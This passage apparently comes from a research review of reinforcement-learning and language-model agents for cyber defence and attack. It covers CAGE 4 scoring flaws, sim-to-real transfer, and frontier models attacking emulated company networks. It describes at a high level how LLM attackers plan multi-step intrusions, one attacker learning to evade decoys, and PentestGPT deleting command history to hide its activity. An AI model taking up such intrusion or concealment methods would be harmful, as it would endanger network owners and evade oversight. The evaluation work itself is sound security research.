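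Entries that used human knowledge also did best in the contest. KEEP finished fifth of fourteen with −193.68, while the winner scored −113.81. King and colleagues report that KEEP was the best entry that did not rely on hand-written rules. None of the four teams above it released its code, so researchers compare new defenders with KEEP and H-MARL Expert, which they can run, even though these are not the best defenders built for CAGE 4.

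### Language models as defenders

Castro and colleagues used LLMs as the blue agents. The LLMs received a written description of each step and replied with an action and a reason. The study tested GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, all long superseded, and used GPT-4o-mini, the fastest, for teams made up entirely of LLMs. With two episodes per condition, these teams averaged −2,547 across the different attackers. Teams using a retrained version of KEEP averaged −493. The LLM teams took 4,705 seconds on average, about 104 times as long as the KEEP teams' 45 seconds, excluding KEEP's training time.

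Two episodes are very few, but the gap is several times larger than the variation Castro and colleagues observed. Part of the gap came from the instructions. The prompt didn't mention the reward and warned that restoring a machine disrupts its user, so the LLM they examined most closely avoided restoring and placed decoys instead. The prompt also gave the LLMs no way to wait. In about a fifth of its decisions in one episode, that LLM was still deploying a decoy but ordered an analysis anyway. Rice and colleagues point out that the simulator discards such orders.

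A more recent paper, *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026), reached the opposite result in a different simulator, Cyberwheel, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. The simulated networks had 15, 100 and 1,010 machines. One controller chose which part of the network to defend, and another chose whether to place a decoy there, isolate a machine or do nothing. The LLMs had no training for the task, while the RL defenders were trained separately for each network size.

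On the largest network, with the LLM Llama-3.3-70B in both roles, the attacker spread to another machine in 1% of steps and never achieved its final goal. Against the RL defender, it spread in about 18% of steps and achieved its goal in about 15%. The choice of action mattered most. When the LLM chose only where to act and an RL policy chose what to do, the attacker spread in 11.75% of steps. Two other LLMs produced exactly the same figures in that arrangement, which suggests that their choices had almost no effect on what the RL policy did.

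Doppalapudi and colleagues ran 20 episodes per condition with a single random seed (the starting number for a program's random choices) and a scripted attacker. The RL defender also got much worse as the network grew, so on the largest network the LLM was compared with a weak defender. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume the 2025 ranking holds for LLMs in general. Llama-3.3-70B is an old model, and neither study indicates how the strongest models of late 2026 would do in CAGE 4. On emulated networks, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that newer LLM defenders reduced attackers' success rates from 41–100% to 0–55%.

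### Language models as teachers and attackers

One way to avoid the slowness of LLMs is to use them only during training. Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Expert*, did this in CAGE 1 and 2. Their program records the situation whenever the attacker spreads to a new machine. Once every ten rounds of training, it sends up to twenty recent failures to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which recommends a response for each machine, such as analysing or restoring it. If the RL agent chooses a recommended action the next time the attacker spreads to that machine, it receives a small bonus:

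r̃ = r + 0.01w

Here r is the simulator's reward and r̃ is the reward used for training. The weight w is 1 for the recommended action and smaller for related ones. The LLM never chooses an action itself, and the trained defender runs without it.

The guided agent scored −61.3 against B-line in CAGE 2 after 100,000 training steps, compared with −89.7 for ordinary PPO. After 300,000 steps the scores were −17.9 and −21.5. The final scores against Meander were even closer, at −28.6 and −30.4, so in CAGE 2 the guidance mainly made learning faster. The program also rewards the agent for restoring any newly infected machine that the LLM didn't mention, so the comparison with ordinary PPO can't show how much of the benefit came from the LLM's advice and how much from this built-in rule.

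LLMs have also made attackers stronger. In *A Red Teaming Framework*, an LLM sets a goal every twenty steps and an RL policy chooses the individual actions. With a small LLM, Qwen3-1.7B, this attacker compromised at least one machine defended by H-MARL Expert in each of 200 episodes. The best LLM alone did so in 30% of episodes. RL alone never did, because it learned to repeat a single scouting action, but the researchers had designed the rewards for the combined attacker. Counting episodes with at least one compromised machine is a lenient measure of an attacker's success, since the defenders may restore the machine a few steps later.

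*Trident* (2026) measured how much defenders' scores fell against an attacker that used a trained LLM of 7 billion parameters to plan. In CAGE 4 they fell by an average of 628%, meaning the defenders' losses were about seven times as large. In Cyberwheel the attacker cut the defender's reward by more than 99%. It also learned to avoid decoys without being instructed to.

### The audit of CAGE 4 scores

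Rice and colleagues first reran KEEP and H-MARL Expert and reproduced both published scores. They then compared the two defenders on the same 100 episodes and examined the simulator's code to find out what contributed to each score.

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | −193.68 | −129.53 |
| Reproduced score | −191.34 | −131.34 |
| 95% interval | −202.61 to −180.07 | −140.61 to −122.08 |
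| Score on the 100 shared episodes | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Restore orders per episode | 77.46 | 37.20 |
| Share of the loss due to the charge for these orders | 41.4% | 27.3% |
| Score against a more damaging attacker | −1,115.65 | −842.76 |

The intervals are about 20 points wide, while only 4.65 points separate first and second place on the contest's leaderboard. Most of the uncertainty comes from KEEP's random choice of actions. The organisers' script fixes the random numbers that create each scenario but not those the defender uses, so every published score is a single sample from the scores possible.

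To measure this effect, Rice and colleagues ran KEEP several times on each of the 100 scenarios. Its score on the same scenario had a standard deviation of 59.39, while differences in difficulty between scenarios had a standard deviation of only 21.03. The share of the variance due to KEEP's own sampling is therefore

59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) ≈ 88.9%

with an interval from 71.6% to 99.8%. One unlucky choice early in an episode can change everything the attacker does afterwards.

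For KEEP, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of √(59.39² + 21.03²) / 10, or about 6.3 points. If the top two entries vary as much as KEEP, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 8.9 points, roughly twice the gap between them, so the contest didn't establish which was better. They may vary less, but the leaderboard doesn't report their spread. Making KEEP always take its most probable action doesn't solve this, because its score then falls to −552.

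#### Points lost for restoring machines

The simulator deducts one point for every Restore order, a penalty missing from the contest's published reward tables. H-MARL Expert leads KEEP by 50.89 points on the shared episodes, and 40.3 of those points come from issuing fewer Restore orders. Some penalty is reasonable, but a reader who doesn't know about it could easily conclude that H-MARL Expert is much better at stopping attackers.

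The simulator also deducts points for restorations that never happen. If an agent orders a restoration while it is still busy with an earlier action, the simulator discards the order without an error message but still deducts the point. KEEP and H-MARL Expert both check whether an agent is busy. Rice and colleagues switched off this check in H-MARL Expert and ran the same 100 episodes again. It carried out the same actions on the network and protected it equally well, but its score fell from −136.43 to −282.41. The observation described in the contest's documentation doesn't show whether an agent is busy, so other entrants could have lost points this way without knowing why.

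Accurate restoration doesn't guarantee a good score either. KEEP's restorations targeted an infected machine 45.6% of the time. Rice and colleagues raised this to 65.2% with a rule that had access to every machine's true infection status and overrode KEEP to restore infected machines. The rule scored 333 points worse than KEEP because it sent hundreds of orders to busy agents. When it waited for agents to finish, it carried out the same actions and its score was statistically indistinguishable from KEEP's.

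#### A more damaging attacker

Rice and colleagues also wrote an attacker called Wrecker, which has the same actions as the standard one but different priorities. It gains administrator permissions sooner, keeps returning to machines it already controls, and spends most of its time there doing damage. Both defenders lost about six times as many points against it. Wrecker needed no LLM and no training, so even a simple change in an attacker's priorities can make a defender's usual score a poor predictor of how well it will do.

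Rice and colleagues also tested KEEP against eight hand-written attackers from *Trident*. KEEP lost fewer points to seven of them than to the standard attacker, which suggests that the standard attacker isn't simply too easy. KEEP's losses ranged from 99 to 1,116 points depending on the attacker, a spread far larger than the differences between leading entries.

#### Training the same defender again

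A published score also describes only one trained copy of a defender. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch three times, after correcting some faults in its training program. As released, the program trained on a single network layout and discarded twenty of every twenty-five episodes it generated. They stopped training at the point where, according to a comment in the code, the policy stops improving, but two of the three copies were still changing. The copies scored −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97, and only one matched the released version.

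### Which comparisons hold up

H-MARL Expert's lead over KEEP still stands after the audit. It is far larger than the random variation, it appears on identical scenarios, and it remains against Wrecker, where the penalty for restorations is only a small part of either defender's loss. Researchers can therefore use CAGE 4 to compare particular trained defenders, provided they state the conditions. Rice and colleagues ask them to report the exact trained copy, the random seeds, the spread of results, what was scored, the scenario and the attacker. Researchers should also state whether they counted the actions a defender ordered or those it completed.

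Rice and colleagues examined five published sets of comparisons, and none gave enough of this information. In one, Qu and colleagues compared their new defender, which scored −131.6, with H-MARL Meta, which scored −181.62. A comparison with H-MARL Expert, which scored −129.53, would have shown no improvement. The new defender also used seven agents, while the standard scenario has five.

Even a careful comparison of scores doesn't show how well a defender would protect a company. CAGE 4 gives the defender only a few actions and doesn't penalise it for stolen data. Tholl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody used agents trained in CybORG operationally, mainly because real attackers and defenders aren't confined to predefined rules and a few actions. A year later, Rice and colleagues knew of no defender in production that had learned its responses through RL. Companies instead automate some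 responses with playbooks, which are fixed instructions to isolate or reinstall a machine when a particular alert appears. King and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would have to translate KEEP's actions for a real network and study how its decisions affect the people who work there.

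## Experiments that move trained agents into new environments

An agent trained in a simulator is useful to an organisation only if its policy still works on real machines. Hicks and colleagues divide this sim-to-real gap into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, including its simulated users and attackers, and the real one. The modelling gap comes from turning a network into a reinforcement learning problem, which requires choosing what the agent observes, what it can do, how time passes and what earns a reward. A more realistic copy of the network narrows only the virtualisation gap, so even an agent trained on a working company's network could fail because of the modelling gap.

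### Failures in each part of the gap

Many examples come from a Swedish experiment reported in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained defensive agents in a simulator, ran them on a cyber range of 37 virtual machines, and listed what went wrong.

Some failures came from the virtualisation gap. The defenders acted as if their commands always worked, but on the range some never ran because the monitoring system's queue was full. The simulated staff could switch machines on, as real staff can, so they restarted machines the defender had just shut down. The researchers eventually removed this ability, which made the range easier to run but less like an office. Attackers can also differ from their simulated versions, and even attackers that acted more slowly confused the Cardiff entry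 in CAGE 2.

The modelling gap produces different failures:

- **Observations.** Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents*, describe an attacker that received a list of machines in the order it had discovered them. It failed when the order or number of machines changed, even where the attack it had learned would still have worked.
- **Actions.** Nyberg and colleagues' first command for isolating a machine also blocked its alerts, so the defender could no longer detect anything that happened on it.
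- **Timing.** In many simulators the attacker, users and defender take turns. On the Swedish range everything happened at once, and some alerts arrived after the defender had already shut down the machine concerned.
- **Reward.** Kunz and colleagues' penalty for invalid actions taught their attacker never to try a connection.

### From Cyberwheel to two other simulators

Simulators also differ from one another, and researchers can study those differences without the cost of running real machines. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained an attacker in Cyberwheel, then ran it in NetSecGame and CyberBattleSim without training its policy further in either.

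Cyberwheel represents a network as hosts, subnets and routers with a firewall, and researchers can change all of these in a configuration file, according to *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025). NetSecGame is fairly similar. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) describes it as a simulated company network where agents scan machines, find and exploit services, and copy out data. Agents see only what they have discovered. CyberBattleSim, which uses a graph of planted vulnerabilities and passwords, is less like Cyberwheel.

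#### Mapping states and actions

A policy π from Cyberwheel can't read another simulator's observations or issue its commands. Saika and colleagues therefore put a translator on each side of it. If s is an observation in the new simulator, the action taken there is

a = ψ(π(φ(s)))

The state mapping φ converts the observation into the form the policy learned to use. For each machine, it records how far the attack has progressed, whether the attacker can reach the machine or already controls it, and whether it is the target. It also adds the attacker's previous action and reward. The policy then chooses either a machine to attack further or no action. The action mapping ψ converts this choice into a command in the new simulator. If the policy chooses a file server that is ready to be exploited, ψ produces an exploit command in NetSecGame but a connection command in CyberBattleSim.

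Both mappings are hand-written rules. Even with these rules, the numbers in the observations differ between simulators because networks have different sizes and rewards have different scales. Saika and colleagues therefore added an encoder, a small neural network that converts observations from both simulators into a common form. During training, a second network is trained to identify which simulator each encoded observation came from, and the encoder is adjusted until the second network can't do so. A third network has to reconstruct the original observation, which prevents the encoder from discarding all the information. Training the encoder requires only observations from random play, with no rewards from the new simulator.

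#### The results

| Attacker | Wins in Cyberwheel | Wins in NetSecGame | Wins in CyberBattleSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | 0.2% | 0% |
| Trained policy, no alignment | 21.7% | 13.5% | – |
| With hand-written alignment | 99.1% | 47.4% | 0% |
| With hand-written alignment and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% | 100% |

The policy clearly carried over to NetSecGame, but the encoder didn't help it there. Saika and colleagues emphasise that the encoder reduced the drop in performance between the two simulators from 51.7 percentage points to 15.3. But the drop shrank because the encoder made the policy worse in Cyberwheel, not better in NetSecGame, so it wouldn't help someone attack the new network.

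In CyberBattleSim, the attacker won all 20 episodes with the encoder and did nothing without it. But the version without the encoder seems to have been a weak comparison, because Saika and colleagues had reshaped CyberBattleSim's raw observations to fit the policy's input, so the same position in the input could mean something different in each simulator. The test shows that observations need matching meanings, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the encoder and how much from the hand-written translation.

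The translator also carried out part of the attack. At one stage it kept trying to connect until the attacker controlled the machine, and at another it tried every vulnerability in turn. The random attacker did not have this help and chose from CyberBattleSim's own actions. A random attacker using the same translator would have been a better baseline, especially because the target network was a simple chain of 12 machines and the attacker needed only eight of them.

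The attacker had 500 steps in CyberBattleSim but only 25 in NetSecGame, where it also had to explore the network before it could attack. Its higher win rate in CyberBattleSim therefore doesn't mean that CyberBattleSim is more similar to Cyberwheel than NetSecGame is.

#### What Saika and colleagues measured in emulation

The paper's abstract also reports a result from emulated virtual machines, but this is a measure of similarity, not of success. Saika and colleagues compared how often the transferred attackers used each of five types of action with how often an attacker evaluated directly on the emulator did. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

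JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

P and Q are the two attackers' proportions of each type of action, and the sums run over the five types. The divergence is zero if the proportions are identical. It was 0.087 for the attacker transferred from Cyberwheel, 0.085 for one transferred from NetSecGame, and 0.111 for the original Cyberwheel attacker.

The transferred attackers were therefore slightly more similar to the emulator's own. But this measure ignores the order of actions and the machines they target. Two attackers that scan and exploit equally often would have a divergence of zero even if one always scanned first and the other always exploited first, though only the one that scanned first would be likely to break in. Saika and colleagues give no win rates for emulation and leave the full results to future work. They expect further difficulties in emulation,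 such as exploits that don't match the installed version of a program and services that respond differently from one attempt to the next.

### Attempts on small emulated networks

Other researchers have run trained agents on virtual machines. CybORG's developers were among the first. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites a 66% success rate for policies moved from CybORG's simulator to its emulator. Outsiders couldn't repeat the test because the emulator was never released. Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023) report in *NASimEmu* that CybORG's developers told them work on the emulator had stopped.

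Janisch and colleagues built a simulator and an emulator that accept the same actions. They trained an attacker in the simulator and ran it on an emulated network of ten virtual machines, including the router and the attacker's own machine. The attacker moved through the network and recovered the protected data within 17 steps. During the run, connections sometimes dropped and exploits sometimes failed for no obvious reason, which did not happen in the simulator.

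The attacker recovered by trying again, which worked partly by luck. A failed action left its observation unchanged, and the policy had no memory, so it usually chose the same action again. Retrying works when a failure is temporary, but if the service had been patched, the attacker could have kept trying an exploit that would never work. A single successful run shows that the transfer is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

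#### CyGIL: a simulator built from records of a real one

Researchers at Canada's defence research agency tried to narrow the gap from the other direction, by generating the simulator from an emulated network. Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, called their system CyGIL. It first runs an attacker on virtual machines, using a standard tool for security exercises, and records what the attacker observes before and after each action. It then estimates the probability of each outcome by counting:

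P(o′ | o, a) = (number of times action a in situation o led to o′) / (number of times a was tried in o)

If an attempt to spread to another machine worked seven times out of ten, it works 70% of the time in the simulator. Nobody has to write rules for how Windows or a firewall behaves. The agent's observations and actions are the same in both environments.

Training an attacker entirely on the emulated network took 7 to 20 days, depending on the algorithm. In the generated simulator, three algorithms averaged about 6 to 26 minutes. At first this saved little time, because collecting enough records took about as long as training in emulation. Ten days of random actions weren't enough, since a random attacker rarely gets far enough into a network to record what happens there.

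Li and colleagues solved this by alternating between emulation and simulation. They trained an attacker in emulation for 35.5 hours, built a simulator from the records, and trained a better attacker in it. They then ran that attacker in emulation for about another hour to collect records from more promising routes, and rebuilt the simulator. An attacker trained in the new simulator for four minutes found the best route in all 50 tests on the emulated network. This was possible because the simulator can combine steps from different runs into a route that no earlier attacker had completed.

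When the attacker tries an action that isn't in the records, the simulator usually leaves the situation unchanged. This is reasonable for an attacker, because most unrecorded actions would fail anyway. It works less well for a defender, because intruders and staff keep changing the network whatever the defender does.

The 50 tests also used the network that had supplied the records. In the follow-up work, Li and colleagues replaced the attacker's list of machines with a much simpler observation. The attacker now received only which kinds of information it had collected and whether its last action had found anything new. They then tested it on four altered networks, in which they had changed addresses, renamed machines, added and removed some, and moved others between subnets. The attacker completed all ten runs on each network.

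This worked because the vulnerabilities and connections needed for the attack were still there. However, with the simpler observation, the attacker could no longer choose a particular target and sent each command to every machine where it might work. That would probably be easy to notice on a monitored network.

#### Training without a simulator

Du and Kiekintveld avoided the transfer by training a defender directly on an emulated network of eight machines. They call this an operational network, but its users and attackers were scripted. The defender could act every five seconds. Eight copies of the network ran in parallel for three days, enough for at most about 4,100 eight-minute episodes. Because this was so little experience, the defender learned a model that predicts how the network will respond, and practised mostly on those predictions.

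The new defender lost an average of 48 against a cautious attacker and 38 against a bolder one, roughly half as much as two RL algorithms without such a model. A hand-written rule lost 138 and 88. During training, however, the researchers told the new defender what the attacker had actually done, so that it could learn to predict the attacker's next move. The other algorithms didn't receive this information, and a real intruder wouldn't supply it. The experiment shows that training in emulation is feasible on a very small network, but Du and Kiekintveld didn't compare the resulting defender with one trained in a simulator.

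### Defending 37 machines for two hours

The Swedish range study is the strongest test of transfer among these experiments. Its network, built on a range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, has separate areas for office computers, internal servers, outward-facing servers and monitoring. In most runs with simulated employees, they sent emails, opened files and used remote desktops while an automated attacker spent two hours trying to spread. A defender could shut down a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

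Nyberg and colleagues trained two RL agents in a simulator with varied networks and attackers. One learned from perfectly accurate alerts, and the other from alerts with a 1% chance of a false alert and a 1% chance of a missed one at each step of an attack. Both represented the network as a graph of related facts, so they could cope with machines being added or removed. When the researchers removed up to three machines at random, the results did not change significantly.

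#### How the costs worked

The owners of the scenario had rated each machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). At each step the defender paid

Σ (C + I) + Σ A

The first sum covers machines the attacker controlled, and the second covers machines the defender had shut down. Blocking a machine's outside traffic carried a penalty of half its availability rating.

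The payroll server had ratings of C = 2, I = 5 and A = 5. The penalty was 7 per step for an intruder on it and 5 for shutting it down, so for that machine alone, a shutdown was worthwhile only if the chance that it would otherwise be compromised was above 5/7, or about 71%. The file server had ratings of C = 2, I = 2 and A = 4. Its penalties for an intruder and a shutdown were equal, so a shutdown was worthwhile only if it also protected other machines.

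#### What the defenders achieved

The "Guided" attacker focused on the fastest route to the payroll server, while the "Exploratory" attacker chose targets more randomly. The table shows average total cost, so lower numbers are better.

| Defender | Guided, no staff | Guided, with staff | Exploratory, no staff | Exploratory, with staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
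| Hand-written rule | 4,721 | 9,525 | 11,586 | 12,157 |
| RL, trained on accurate alerts | 6,307 | 13,205 | 12,422 | 14,270 |
| RL, trained with errors | 3,214 | 5,812 | 7,779 | 8,597 |
| People | – | 2,956 | – | 2,875 |

The rule responded to every alert that matched a step of an attack. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that the RL agents did better than the rule overall, but on total cost only the agent trained with errors did. The other RL agent did worse than the rule in every condition. It was the best at keeping the attacker out, but it shut down so much of the network that the shutdowns cost more than the attack.

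The evidence for even the better agent is modest against the Exploratory attacker. With staff present, its costs had a standard deviation of 4,745, and each automated defender had only about 30 runs across all four conditions, so its average advantage of about 2,300 over doing nothing could easily be partly due to chance. Against the Guided attacker, doing nothing cost less than using any of the automated defenders.

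False alerts explain much of this. When staff were working and there was no attacker, the monitoring system falsely reported each attack step 3.3% of the time on average. This error rate is more than three times the one the better agent had met in training. The defender checked for new alerts every 30 seconds, or 240 times in two hours, so it would receive about eight false reports of the average step. Against the Guided attacker, having staff at work raised the better agent's costs by 80% and roughly doubled those of the rule and the other RL agent.

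The five people, who all had experience of analysing logs, handled false alerts far better. Against the Guided attacker, their defensive actions incurred an average penalty of 815, compared with 4,157 for the better RL agent. They let the attacker do slightly more damage, with a penalty of 2,141 compared with 1,655, but their defence disrupted much less work. Their total penalty was about the same as for doing nothing. Against the Exploratory attacker, where doing nothing incurred a high penalty, they did much better than every automated defender, though only two people took part in that condition.

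The people had the same two commands as the agents, but they worked from the monitoring system's own dashboard. The agents received alerts only after a program had sorted them into a fixed list of attack steps, and the program kept most alerts, whatever their cause. Some of the people's advantage may have come from seeing details that the agents never received. If so, giving the agents better observations might help more than training them further.

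The do-nothing defender also exposed a fault in the experiment. The attacker had been malfunctioning for several rounds, and the researchers had credited the defenders with stopping it until they found that doing nothing succeeded too. After that, they began each day with an undefended run to check that the attacker still worked.

#### How close this comes to a company

Nyberg and colleagues found several earlier studies that tested RL defenders on emulated networks, all with fewer than ten machines. The range's thirty-seven machines are an advance, and about as many as an accountancy practice with thirty staff might have. But the attack lasted two hours, compared with two weeks in Mandiant's median case, and the range had one automated attacker with two settings.

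These experiments show that a policy can work in a new environment that preserves the structure it relies on, such as the stages of an attack or the route between vulnerable machines. There is very little evidence that this works on networks the size of a large company's. One of the more ambitious plans was from Britain's defence laboratory, which intended to move a defending agent from its PrimAITE simulator to PalisAIDE, which includes physical hardware. Hicks and colleagues cite a report that this had some success after significant engineering effort.

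## Frontier models attacking emulated company networks

Unlike the trained agents in the Swedish range study, an LLM agent doesn't need a program to sort its observations into a fixed list. Researchers can therefore put a general-purpose model on an emulated network it has never seen, give it a target and watch how far it gets.

### Why evaluators moved beyond puzzles

Most early evaluations of LLM attackers used capture-the-flag tasks. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Incalmo* that many of these tasks don't require breaking into a machine, and that the harder ones usually involve only one machine. They also suspect that models do well on some tasks because public solutions were in their training data.

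The best models also have little room left to improve on single tasks. In Irregular's tests of individual network-attack skills, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. They differed more in scenarios with several steps.

Two models with similar scores on single tasks can perform very differently on a network, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. If an attack has 32 steps and an agent completes each one independently with probability p, it completes the whole attack with probability p³², which is about 14% for p = 0.94 and 72% for p = 0.99. Real agents can do better than this formula predicts because they can retry a step or find another route. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, AISI reported continued improvement on puzzles and "significant improvement" on multi-step attacks.

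### How a range run works

A run starts on a machine that the evaluators provide, usually running Kali Linux, a version of Linux with security-testing tools. The evaluators give the model an objective, such as copying data from a protected database, but don't tell it how to achieve it. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the output, and the model then decides what to do next.

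*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs on The Last Ones, an AISI range, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes). No model can process that much text at once, so the agent's software periodically compresses the record of the attack. A password found early on is useful hours later only if the compressed record still includes it.

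A run's token budget can determine whether it succeeds. According to Zorz, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 50 million, it would have recorded at least half of the successes as failures. AISI also found that raising token limits changes how fast the most capable models appear to be improving.

The Last Ones has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, so evaluators can measure how far an agent got even if it never reached the database. This is especially useful while every model is failing. However, the milestones assume a planned route, and an agent that finds a shortcut may skip some of them. Partial progress is harder to score on a range without a planned route, because nobody knows in advance which steps an agent will need.

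A run ends when the agent reaches the objective, gives up, or runs out of time or tokens, and evaluators need to report which happened.

### Incalmo: letting the model plan in high-level steps

Singer and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built 40 emulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. They generated 30 with a program and designed the other ten by hand, using earlier research and public accounts of real breaches. One network imitates the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. The Equifax intruders got in through web servers with a flaw that had been public for two months. They found unencrypted passwords on one server and used them to reach the databases.

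The researchers first tested existing systems, most of which have an LLM write low-level commands directly, on the ten hand-designed networks. The systems achieved very little. The logs show that even in the best system, between 47% and 90% of the commands, depending on the model and the network, had nothing to do with a successful attack, and the model got many of the relevant commands wrong. A faulty exploit sets an agent back more on a chain of machines than in a puzzle, because the agent never discovers what lies behind the machine it failed to take.

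One system, PentestGPT, often wasted effort trying to hide its activity by deleting the command history on the attacker's own machine. The models also had to process too much text. In one case, a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths, all of which stayed in the model's input.

#### Separating the plan from its execution

In Incalmo, the LLM chooses among five high-level tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher permissions, search a machine for information, and copy data out. Ordinary programs then carry out the chosen task. At the accountancy practice, the model might choose to move to the file server. A program would then look up the server's known flaws, pick a matching exploit from a library and run it.

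Incalmo also stores what the agent has discovered in a database outside the model. A second service works out which routes through the network those discoveries make possible. The model can query both, so it doesn't have to search a long transcript for, for example, a password it found earlier.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks, while the best earlier system, using the same model, succeeded on three. Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 in model usage.

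"Success" here meant taking at least one valuable machine or file in at least one of five attempts. That is a generous definition. An agent with only a 30% chance per attempt would meet it with probability

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

But Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts on 28 of the networks, so the definition doesn't explain most of the result. It took everything of value on only nine networks, though, and sometimes the model stopped after taking the first valuable item.

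#### How much the high-level tasks contributed

Singer and colleagues then removed parts of Incalmo and tested it again on the ten hand-designed networks with ten different LLMs. Without the high-level tasks, none of the models succeeded on any network, even though they could still query the database and choose from 19 smaller actions, such as reading a file. Removing the database and route service from the planner did less harm, with each model succeeding on one to five fewer networks than it had with the full version of Incalmo.

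The choice of model mattered little. Complete versions of Incalmo succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks whichever LLM did the planning. Small models using Incalmo did better than large ones writing their own commands. Singer and colleagues concluded that the level of abstraction at which a model plans matters more than its size.

However, the comparison combines two changes, because high-level tasks shorten the plan and also hand the skilled work to programs that human experts wrote. Another experiment helps to separate them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 planned with the same five tasks, but copies of the model carried them out instead of the expert programs, with at most ten exchanges per task. It failed on all three networks tested. When the model handled only the moves between machines and the expert programs did everything else, it succeeded on all three. The 2025 result therefore depended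 on reliable execution as well as high-level planning, although the limit of ten exchanges may have made the model look worse at execution than it was.

The three networks where Incalmo failed needed one scan from outside and another from inside. The model didn't seem to take into account that a scan can give different results from a different position, which is basic knowledge for a human intruder.

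None of the 40 networks had defenders, and all of their flaws were publicly known. The same team planted the flaws and built the attack programs, so the programs probably ran more reliably than they would on an unfamiliar network. Singer and colleagues couldn't test OpenAI's reasoning models or GPT-5, because safeguards in the public service stopped those models from carrying out attacks.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

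AISI's range tests depend much less on expert-written attack programs. In the original evaluation of The Last Ones, a standard agent alternated between reasoning and action, using Kali Linux and some additional security tools. The model had to plan the attack and work out how to carry out each part.

To reach the protected database in The Last Ones, an agent must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords and spread between machines. It must also do some reverse engineering, which means working out how a program behaves without its source code. AISI estimates the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

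Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack on an emulated company network. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version doubled the original's success rate and was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower. That range simulates an industrial control system, a computer system that operates physical equipment.

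| Model | Range | Completed runs | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 or 3 of 10 | 6–51% or 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

Reports of GPT-5.5's result differ. gentic.news, comparing it with the first version of Mythos Preview, reports two completed runs out of ten. Yellow reports three in its article on the later version of Mythos Preview. The higher figure may include a later run or a rerun, but neither outlet explains the difference. In its own summary, AISI says only that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step simulations. The discrepancy matters little, because ten runs can't distinguish a 20% success rate from a 30%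 one.

#### What ten runs can establish

The intervals in the table come from Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples. If a model succeeds in a proportion p̂ of n runs, the interval is

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For three successes in ten runs, p̂ = 0.3 and n = 10, which gives a range from about 11% to about 60%. A model that usually fails and one that usually succeeds could both produce this result.

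Even the improvement from three completed runs to six is uncertain. If the two versions were equally capable and nine of their 20 runs succeeded, the later version would have six or more of those successes by chance about 18% of the time. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, which is separate evidence that it was better, but it did so in only three of ten runs, so the interval for its success rate there is just as wide.

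The improvement also looks smaller when measured step by step. Under the formula p³², a 30% chance of finishing The Last Ones corresponds to a 96.3% success rate on each step, and a 60% chance to 98.4%. A modest gain in reliability could therefore have doubled the number of completed attacks without the model having learned a new kind of attack. That increase would still matter a great deal to a company with similar weaknesses.

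More runs would narrow the intervals. An evaluator would need about 80 runs to estimate a success rate near 30% to within ten percentage points. Long runs take time and money, and testing several models on several networks multiplies both. Singer and colleagues calculated that running nine systems with ten LLMs on all 40 of their networks, five times each, could cost $270,000 and take 937 days if the runs were done one after another.

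### Zero Energy: a network with no planted route

In The Last Ones, AISI planted a route to the database, so an agent that searched well enough would find it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a test of whether models can discover and exploit a route on their own in a network where nobody intended to leave one.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with SpecterOps, an American security company. The NCSC helped review its security design. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate account systems for corporate, management and research work, so an intruder who takes over the corporate accounts doesn't automatically control the research machines. Other protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted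 internal traffic, and automated security software on the machines.

The agent started on a Kali Linux machine connected to the network but had no network passwords. Its objective was to recover the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research systems, which would give it control of them. According to Zorz, AISI gave the agents only this objective.

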